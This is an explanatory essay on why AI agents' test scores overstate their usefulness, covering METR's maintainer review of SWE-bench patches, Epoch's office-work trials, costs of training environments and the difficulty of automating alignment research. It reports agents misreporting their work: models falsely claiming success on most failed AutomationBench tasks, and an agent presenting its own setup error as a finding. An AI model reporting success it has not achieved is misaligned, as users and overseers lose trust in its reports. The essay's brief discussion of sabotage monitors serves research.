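In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind based on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 programming tasks that OpenAI had screened. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, which are also Python projects. They reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the tasks. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The hidden tests had passed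 265 of the changes and failed the other 31, which METR included to check whether good work was failing the tests. It found this on one of the 27 issues that the 31 changes covered.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, because it had not asked the agents to write any, and removed stray debugging files beforehand, both of which favoured the agents.

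Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so they would reject some changes however good the code was. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected score of 50%.

On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged the models' changes on about 21%, or a little over 30% after correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency. According to METR, the correction narrows the gap from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Even after the correction, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

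The correction is based on only 47 human changes, and METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. METR also warns that reviewers may have recognised some of the human changes. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the real gap is somewhat smaller.

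Some rejected changes passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These problems varied considerably between models with similar test results. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also in code quality and hardly showed in the test results.

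There is also weak evidence that the gap widened by 9.6 points a year. The trend mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release, and it reverses for scikit-learn.

METR claims that someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real issues will overestimate how useful the model is. It does not present these results as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. All five models are now more than a year old, so the 24 points may not apply to current ones.

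An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, looked at more of what a finished change needs, including new tests and documentation. METR chose 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, which had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault.

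| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the core function, faults were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. The formula of Abdulsalam and colleagues subtracts a feature's share among failures from its share among successes. For a correct core function, that gives 75% minus 0%. For adequate documentation it gives 25% minus 11%, and for clean formatting 25% minus 27%, which is practically nothing. Training a model on these attempts would strongly reinforce working code and barely reinforce the rest. This is only an illustration, since the formula applies to many attempts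 at the same task and METR had four successes on different tasks.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work had taken. It calls these estimates very rough. Both projects have strict standards, and a smaller project might have accepted some of the code without changes.

### Research and office work

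Most office work has no test suite, so a person has to review the result. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, got about as much context as a new employee would, and made one attempt without help. Epoch's researchers scored the results against the standards they set for human staff.

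In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics, crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read.

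A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

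This is a small test at one organisation, whose staff set the standard and did the grading. The choice of tasks also makes it more likely that a model will fail all of them. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and a test will always look unsolved if each task is removed once a model can do it. Progress on the remaining tasks may be fast. If Epoch kept the tasks and rubrics the same, scores rose 17 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in about a month.

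Results on freelance projects are similar and cover a wider range of work. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare a model's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, such as an architectural drawing, an animation or a web application. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so not all of the gain came from better models.

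Models also struggle when information is scattered. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 had the highest score but met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Agents' Last Exam is a collection of more than 1,500 tasks that experts supplied for the University of California, Berkeley. The College Fix reported that every agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on its hardest tier, but it is hard to conclude much from this because those tasks were grouped together for being the hardest.

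Models can sometimes complete long tasks. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent must handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them, while 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%. Something other than length must explain why the best models do well on ORGWorld and badly on AA-Briefcase. Part of the reason may be how much of the work each benchmark counts towards success.

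There is less evidence about vaguely worded requests, because benchmarks mostly avoid them. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes typical tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must follow certain international standards and produce an Excel file. The task specifies nearly everything a colleague might have to ask about. Epoch's own tasks come closer to the vagueness of ordinary work, but they differ from well-defined tasks in many other ways. A cleaner test would give models precise and vague versions of the same task, let them ask questions, and compare the results.

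### Safety research

A poorly judged chart is easy to spot, but a mistake in AI safety research could go unnoticed until it did damage. One leading proposal for aligning very capable AI systems, or ensuring that they act as people intend, is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, argues that this could go badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. It argues that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

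The second part of that definition makes these tasks harder than essay writing. If reviewers disagree at random about an essay, a developer can get a usable score by averaging many reviews, but averaging doesn't remove an error that most reviewers share. Suppose researchers tend to be too impressed by a tidy explanation of why a model is safe. A hundred of them will then approve a tidy but wrong explanation almost as readily as one would, and a model trained on their approval will learn to produce tidy explanations.

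Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why automation could make this worse than it is with human researchers. Training against reviewers removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in a hundred reports, and reviewers can see eight of them. If training removes seven of those eight, reviewers find only one mistake and have good reason to trust the model more, but the two they could not see remain. Agents may also make mistakes unlike those people make, which reviewers have no practice at spotting, or rely on arguments that people cannot evaluate.

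Their last reason is that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent checkers each miss an error 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of the same model might all miss it almost 10% of the time. Agents can draw an overconfident conclusion even from correct results if they treat findings that share a weakness as independent evidence.

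The safety researcher Charlie Griffin adds that some outcomes are unsafe to test. Researchers cannot safely give a very capable model control of critical infrastructure to see whether it would misuse it. The training score for such a task therefore cannot be based on what actually happens, however much a developer is willing to spend. Researchers have to test a safer substitute, such as a simulation, and then judge how well the result would hold in the real case, which is itself a fuzzy task.

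A natural reply is that much empirical safety work is ordinary science. If a researcher proposes a monitor to catch agents that sabotage code, colleagues can plant acts of sabotage, count the monitor's catches and false alarms, and repeat the experiment on another model. Some of this work can also be turned into scored tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe their benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks built with specialised data companies and includes alignment among its 11 domains. Epoch's example of the response limit also partly supports the reply, because the faulty conclusion came from an ordinary experiment and human reviewers caught it.

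The reply is convincing for experiments with a measurable result, which could well be most of the daily work. It is weaker for the step from those experiments to a decision about whether to release a model. Researchers can measure that a monitor catches 95% of the sabotage they planted, but it is much harder to check whether a future model's sabotage would resemble it. If scored training makes agents better at running experiments but not at judging such questions, a laboratory could produce far more safety evidence without getting better at interpreting it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably. They consider the leading approaches to be generalisation from other tasks and scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. They expect both to meet new difficulties in automated alignment research.

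### Whether scoring causes the gaps

These results either compare two ways of judging finished work or report how models did on work that is hard to score. They do not show that training on scores caused the shortfall. A student might also write code that passes the tests but annoys the maintainers. METR raised the training explanation in August 2025 as something "we might expect", given how many developers now train on automatic scores, but its study was not designed to test it. Several other explanations each fit some of the evidence.

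One possible explanation is that the models lacked context. Whether work is acceptable often depends on knowledge that people inside an organisation share but seldom write down. In September 2026, the company Specific Labs tested agents on private business software, where they had to follow each company's own rules on matters such as billing and tax. The top agent, running Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of attempts at ten tasks (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). Unfamiliar conventions may well have held it back, but the tasks could also have been harder than public ones. Missing context cannot explain everything. Epoch gave its models roughly what a new employee gets. The projects in METR's earlier study discuss their work in public and document their standards well, yet the agent still got the formatting wrong in about three-quarters of its submissions.

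*Thin pretraining data* explains failures in some kinds of work better than in others. Pretraining text probably contains far less about how designers arrange charts or how architects build up drawings than about how programmers write code. That could account for many of the failures on freelance projects. It doesn't explain METR's results well, because public code is full of tests, documentation and consistent formatting, so the model had almost certainly read many examples of what it failed to produce.

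Developers may also have had *little commercial interest* in some of the work. GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate, on the grounds that a benchmark for the most advanced models should cover the domains where those models will have the most impact. AI companies may neglect the same fields in training. But software is one of their most valuable markets, and their customers care whether code is maintainable. The difference in code quality between GPT-5 and Anthropic's models suggests that what a developer does in training matters a great deal here, though METR's results don't show whether the difference comes from buying better examples, adding a score for quality or something else.

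Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which the player makes a long series of dependent decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game has no obvious commercial value, but a win is easy to verify. Pretraining might have helped, because people have written about the game for nearly a decade, so Epoch's researchers also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs in the sequel and 17% in the original, while strong players win an estimated 95% and 85% respectively. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. Models can evidently improve fast at a long task with a clear goal, even when the task has little commercial value and they have read less about it. That fits the scoring explanation, but it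 could also be carry-over, since nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained on such games.

A clear measure of success isn't enough by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Success could be measured as a gain in performance, and AI companies badly want agents that can do such research. Yet the agents' best efforts reached only 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. At that price a model cannot practise the task thousands of times, so the task fails Karpathy's condition of efficiency. The task may also be very hard, which would limit a model however it was trained.

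The last rival explanation is that *pass/fail verdicts hide partial progress*. Suppose a job has 14 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently. It will meet all 14 only about 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴). At 95% per requirement the figure is 49%, and at 99% it is 87%. Modest, steady improvement on each requirement can therefore look like a long failure followed by sudden success. This helps explain how Fable 5 could lead AA-Briefcase on the share of criteria met yet complete only 3% of the tasks.

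Strict verdicts cannot explain METR's gap, however. The hidden tests are also all-or-nothing, so METR was comparing two strict standards. METR also repeated its analysis with a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half of what they would be on the tests alone.

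Partial progress is less useful to a user who cannot tell which parts are missing. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which ranks agents on workflows that run across several business applications, counts a task as done only if every check passes. In one analysis of the failures, Anthropic's Opus had wrongly reported success in 72% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. Someone then has to check the whole job to find the missing part, which uses up much of the time saved.

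Only a training experiment could settle how much of the gap comes from scoring. A developer would train two copies of one model on the same programming tasks, scoring one copy with tests alone and the other with tests plus a quality score. Maintainers would then compare changes from both copies and the starting model, reviewing only changes that passed the tests and not knowing which model wrote them. If the copy trained on tests alone wrote no better code than the starting model, while the other copy improved, the scoring function would be the cause. If both copies improved equally, the missing quality score would not matter much. If neither improved, the obstacle would be something else, perhaps the pretraining data or the quality score itself.

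The effect of context is easier to test because the test requires no training. The same model could attempt each task with and without the project's style guide and a few past reviews, then revise its work after a maintainer's comments. A large improvement would mean that the model already had the skill but did not use it by default. Scoring could still be part of the reason it didn't, since a model that has only practised against hidden tests has had little reason to consult a style guide. For commercial interest, the most informative cases are tasks that are easy to score but less valuable, such as games, and tasks that are valuable but hard to score, such as legal or strategic advice.

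On current evidence, scoring is the most plausible main cause of the shortfall in code quality, because models had plenty of good examples and developers had strong reasons to care about it. In design work and animation, scarce data could explain as much of the shortfall as scoring. In open-ended research, the resources each attempt takes and the difficulty of the problems may matter as much as the lack of a score.

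## The view that more scoring functions will close the gaps

If models write untidy code because nobody scored tidiness, the obvious remedy is to score it. People who hold this view accept that training coverage is narrow today, but they think engineers, with funding and increasingly with help from AI models, can write scoring functions for one kind of work after another.

### Why builders expect coverage to work

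In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His five conditions for verifiability are that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes only seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five.

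Some answers will always be hard to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Often, though, people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or test cases. On this view, many scoring functions are missing only because nobody has done that work yet.

Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. This is limited evidence because, as he acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular. A record with almost no hard-to-verify tasks can't show that verifiability made the difference. The condition "possible to solve" also makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can say that any task AI fails at was impossible. His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests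 solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Such a system doesn't need to learn anything useful for other problems, but an employer needs a model that does, because next month's work will differ from the tasks used in training.

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025, set out to cover that wider range. In its launch announcement, it promised simulated environments that capture "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including interruptions, coordination with colleagues and long tasks without clear criteria for success. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare the current state of reinforcement learning to that of language models before OpenAI's GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a separate model for each narrow task. GPT-3, trained on a huge variety of text,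 could pick up a new task from a few examples and often outperformed the specialised models. The founders expect something similar once developers train on thousands of diverse environments instead of a few. They therefore don't think that every task needs its own scoring function, and their view depends partly on skills carrying over from the training environments to new tasks.

They also estimated how much material this would take. By their count, DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. Matching the pretraining budgets of 2025 would take about a thousand times as much computing power as R1's reinforcement learning. If developers reused tasks at the same rate, they would need tasks equivalent to about 6,000 years of human work. The founders settled on roughly 10,000 years and claimed only that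 the order of magnitude is right. That is about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks if the average task would take a person eight hours.

Hardly anyone could write that many tasks by hand, so the founders propose *replication training*. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and must write one that behaves identically. The existing program supplies the right answers. Developers could start with small encryption tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. The founders concede that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of anything. They also doubt that this training would make models competent at management, or at planning outside software.

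### How builders make environments

Software is the most convenient source of tasks, because programmers have already written both the problems and the tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how developers built one collection, SWE-rebench. They started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 30,000 GitHub repositories and filtered them much as Jimenez and colleagues did for SWE-bench. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it, so that software could run the tests before and after the human fix. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the pull requests, and Golubev and colleagues used only about a third of those for training.

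The SWE-smith method avoids much of this waste by installing a project once, in its latest version, and adding new bugs to it. A language model may add a subtle error to a working function or undo an old repair, while a simple program may delete a loop or swap the two branches of a condition. SWE-smith can also combine several small bugs into a harder task. Any change that breaks at least one existing test can become a task. This method can produce an enormous number of tasks, but planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make by accident. Kourabi and Patel think that AI companies probably combine both methods, and that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups for their private code. They report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, and that the developers of Kimi, another Chinese model, can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

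Office work leaves no such record of problems and tests, so builders copy the applications. Some hire developers overseas to rebuild the interface of a site such as DoorDash or Uber Eats. Each task then needs an instruction, a starting state and a condition that the final state must meet, such as an order containing two pizzas and the right address. Since the builder controls the data behind the copy, a short program can check the condition. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies for its ChatGPT Agent. At the usual price of $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million.

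Builders can also combine copies of different programs. A model might be editing code when it receives a simulated Slack message with a request for a different feature, as happens to programmers. Builders don't need to copy software that can run in a container, an isolated package with everything the program needs. The company HUD sells tools that wrap such a program and translate the model's commands, such as a click at certain coordinates, into actions.

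Engineers can build an accounting program but may not know what a good tax return looks like, so builders hire accountants, doctors, lawyers and other specialists, usually for at least three months. These specialists design tasks, write expected solutions and specify how to score the work, sometimes with rubrics.

A program that generates puzzles can also compute the answers, so no specialist is needed. Qu's digit strings and the word problems of Zhang, Neubig and Yue were generated this way. The difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve a 10-step puzzle about 60% of the time, a 50-step puzzle 8% of the time and a 100-step puzzle 0.6% of the time. As the model improves, the developer can lengthen the puzzles to keep the pass rate in the range where the model learns. But such puzzles resemble one another. Erdil,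 Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that generated tasks are less diverse than hand-crafted ones and give weaker signals. They expect AI companies to move away from generated tasks.

### CodeGym

Language models can also do much of the work of building training environments. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary coding problems into environments where a model must use tools to reach the answer instead of writing a program.

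One example in CodeGym asks for the number closest to K in a sorted list. The model cannot see the list, but it has three tools. `observe` returns K and the length of the list, `check` returns the number at a given position, counting from zero, and `done` submits an answer. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and K is 8. The model learns from `observe` that there are five numbers. It checks position 2 and finds 9, checks position 0 and finds 2, checks position 1 and finds 5, then submits 9 and scores 1. It did not need to check position 0, because the list is sorted, but the extra check does not affect its score.

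To build an environment, a language model from ByteDance reads a coding problem with its solution and rewrites parts of the solution as documented tools. Models make mistakes at this, so the pipeline tests whether the environment works. A model generates test inputs, including edge cases, and the original solution computes the right answer to each. The model also writes ten programs that try to solve the problem by calling only the tools. If any program passes every test, the environment is solvable, and each test input becomes a separate task.

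Du and colleagues then removed tasks that needed fewer than 10 tool calls or more than 256, environments with fewer than four tools, and tasks that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved more than once in four attempts. The sorted-list example has only three tools, so it would have been excluded. About 13,000 environments remained, with more than 80,000 tasks that took an average of 44 steps. Nobody had to write 13,000 scoring functions, but every right answer still came from an existing solution.

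They used GRPO to train several models on these tasks. The results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new CodeGym environments | 30.1 | 81.0 |
| Airline customer service (τ-bench) | 26.8 | 31.2 |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 41.4 | 54.4 |
| Customer service, later version (τ²-bench) | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| Household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) | 66.8 | 80.8 |
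| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| General reasoning questions (MMLU-Pro) | 70.0 | 71.2 |

The model gained 51 points on new environments of the same kind and an average of 7 on the other six tests. This fits the plan of covering work domain by domain better than the hope that one big collection will serve for everything. The largest gains outside CodeGym came on retail service and household tasks, which also require many steps. These figures are uncertain, since the household test used only 50 problems and the model had a single training run. Other models gained less, with average improvements of 2.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter version, 4.6 for the 14-billion and 4.1 for the 72-billion. QwQ-32B, which had already trained heavily on reasoning, improved at using tools but lost 3.3 points on the logic puzzles.

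A direct test of Mechanize's prediction would train copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, with the same total number of attempts, and compare them on unfamiliar work. The nearest comparison in the CodeGym study is between the filtered collection and the larger, unfiltered one, under the same training settings. The model averaged 49.6% on the six outside tests after training on the filtered collection and 46.2% after training on the unfiltered one, so adding easy and repetitive tasks made the result worse at a fixed training budget. The comparison can't separate the effects of variety and difficulty, because the filters changed both.

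Environments can also produce examples for a model to imitate. Du and colleagues collected 10,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Its average on the outside tests rose to 47.9%, a gain about three-quarters as large as the one from reinforcement learning. Imitating the programs used to prove the environments solvable instead left the average at 41.3%, slightly below where it started. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

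### What a task costs

The figure of $2,400 in computing power per task, which Barber and Denain cite, comes from Mechanize. Erdil and colleagues assumed that an attempt would run to 500,000 tokens, at the $15 per million that customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4. They also assumed 64 attempts at each task in a training run, and five runs over the task's lifetime:

$$500{,}000\times\frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 64\times 5=\$2{,}400.$$

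For 10,000 tasks, at the two ends of the price range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, the sums are as follows.

| | At $200 a task | At $2,000 a task |
|---|---|---|
| Making the tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| Computing power | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $26 million | $44 million |
| Share spent on making tasks | 8% | 45% |

Erdil and colleagues conclude that cheap tasks cost more in the end. A $200 task costs $2,600 once $2,400 of computing power is included. If 30% of these tasks are too faulty to teach the model anything, each usable one costs $2,600 ÷ 0.7, or about $3,700. A flawless $900 task would cost $3,300 with the same computing power.

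The case depends on the $2,400 figure, and Mechanize, which sells carefully built tasks, had an interest in a high one. The figure was also a forecast. When Erdil and colleagues wrote in August 2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives only $480 over five runs. They also used the price customers pay for computing, which includes the AI company's margin. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task. At $100 of computing power, a usable cheap task costs about $430 and a flawless one $1,000. The cheap tasks would then be the better buy, unless the faulty ones taught the model something harmful.

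Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Greenblatt calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. The 11 million day-long tasks implied by Mechanize's estimate would cost $2.2 billion at the bottom of the interviewees' price range and $22 billion at the top. The higher figure is more than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Sole use of a task costs an AI company about four or five times as much as shared use.

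Greenblatt doubted that better environments would bring a sudden jump in ability. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would mostly keep progress on trend. Investors still expect demand to grow. In July 2026, the contractor firm Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In October, the start-up Plato raised $16 million for simulated jobs from investors including Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

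### Whether expert labour is the limit

If every good task needs a specialist, builders will struggle to get from thousands of tasks to millions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in the August 2026 episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that expert data underlies most of today's progress. He pointed to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgement into environments and worked examples. He thought it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at coding without human experts.

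Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Patel's guest, replied that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to make and how to structure them, and because AI models now do much of the building. He thought removing the last two doublings of expert-made data would not make a huge difference. He guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would halt without it.

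The two men were partly answering different questions. The oil comparison is about removing all expert data, whereas going back two doublings would leave a quarter of it. Both men could be right, because experts could be indispensable even if hiring more of them adds little.

Greenblatt suggested a more direct test of his side. An advanced model would build one training pipeline with current methods and very few human experts, and another with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well. Dwarkesh Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are working on a different experiment that pairs training methods and datasets from different years since 2019. It should help show how much progress came from data, but it will not isolate expert labour. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement in pretraining data to better collection and filtering of internet text, which needs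 few outside experts.

Greenblatt has become more optimistic about models' ability to build environments. In 2025 he expected them to struggle to make good ones mostly on their own, and guessed that they might be able to in about three years. By August 2026 he was calling them "actually pretty good" at it, provided they had some sense of what to make. CodeGym supports this view for problems that already have solutions. It is less relevant to fields like law or medicine, where builders have no comparable stock of solved problems with tests.

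Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the bottleneck was supervision instead. One founder said finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just getting language models to write the tasks.

As evidence of what AI companies will pay for expert data, Dwarkesh Patel mentioned a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. The deal was narrower than a purchase of the company. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes talks about licensing some of the technology and hiring some of the staff. In September, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the hiring deal. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch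 AI and then Mechanize, had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize was expected to continue under another chief executive. The article gives no final price.

The deal is therefore weak evidence about the value of expert data. Google gained a small team that knows how to build environments, which is closer to Greenblatt's "better methods" than to a large workforce of specialists. Google also had a particular reason to pay well, because it was behind its rivals in coding. Dwarkesh Patel was an investor in Mechanize, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026).

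### Markets, faulty copies and long tasks

Builders make the environments that AI companies will buy, which so far have mostly covered mathematics, coding and office work. The range may widen as these markets become crowded. Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on photography, music and design. If models can build environments cheaply, builders could also serve fields too small to justify a $300,000 copy of their software.

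However, covering more tasks would not add the scores missing within each task. More environments with the same kind of tests would not address the complaints of the maintainers in METR's study. Somebody would have to write a scoring function for good design, which is much harder than finding another repository.

Many copies of websites are also poorly made. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders have an AI model write the copy without checking it carefully. If the checkout button doesn't work, every attempt to place an order fails, and the AI company pays for 64 attempts from which the model learns nothing. If the copy accepts an order that the real site would refuse, the model learns something false. Builders can catch the broken button by having a person or, as in CodeGym, a program complete the task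 first, but catching the wrongly accepted order requires someone who knows the real product.

The companies that make the software know it best, and some are cooperating. Benchling has partnered with Anthropic on biology, and Shopify and Stripe have partnered with OpenAI on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks. Other companies are hostile. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Google has tightened its limits on automated access to products like Gmail, which makes them harder to copy, but Google can train its own models on the originals.

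The hardest tasks to cover with scoring functions are those that can't be run in a container. Dwarkesh Patel's examples include persuading the president to do something and making Google much more profitable this quarter. Nobody can undo a failed attempt to persuade the president and try again, and a simulated president would react only as its builders imagined. Greenblatt considers AI research unusually easy to verify, but even there he singles out decisions about the largest experiments, which a company can run only a few times.

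Builders can respond by training on smaller pieces of the job. Greenblatt suggests having a model train small networks on eight chips, or find a subtle bug planted in a training recipe. Such tasks often allow partial credit, because researchers can see when a model is halfway to its target. Erdil and colleagues imagine larger simulations, such as mock online shops and data centres with realistic workloads. None of these includes the decision to commit a large share of a company's computing power to one design.

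For that decision, Greenblatt relies on skills carrying over from the smaller tasks, and he expects this carry-over to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He suspects that the training environments of leading models already look very different from real use, and that carry-over and a little real-world data make up for much of the difference. If he is right, builders can leave large parts of a job unscored, and the number of environments they need depends mainly on how far skills carry over.

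## The view that a model should judge the work instead

Some work will never fit into a simulated environment with a program to score it, but people who want models to judge the work think developers can still train on it. If a language model can tell a good essay, diagnosis or research plan from a poor one, a developer can turn its judgment into a number and train on that. This would extend training to much of what people ordinarily use models for. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended requests, such as those for stories, advice and explanations.

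The argument depends on work being easier to judge than to do, as Wei observed of sudokus. Motwani and colleagues tested this on fiction. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred each small model's chosen stories to its single attempts. The advantage appeared with only two stories to choose from and grew with more. Each small model could therefore recognise better stories than it usually wrote, which leaves room for training to improve its usual writing.

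### Adding up a rubric

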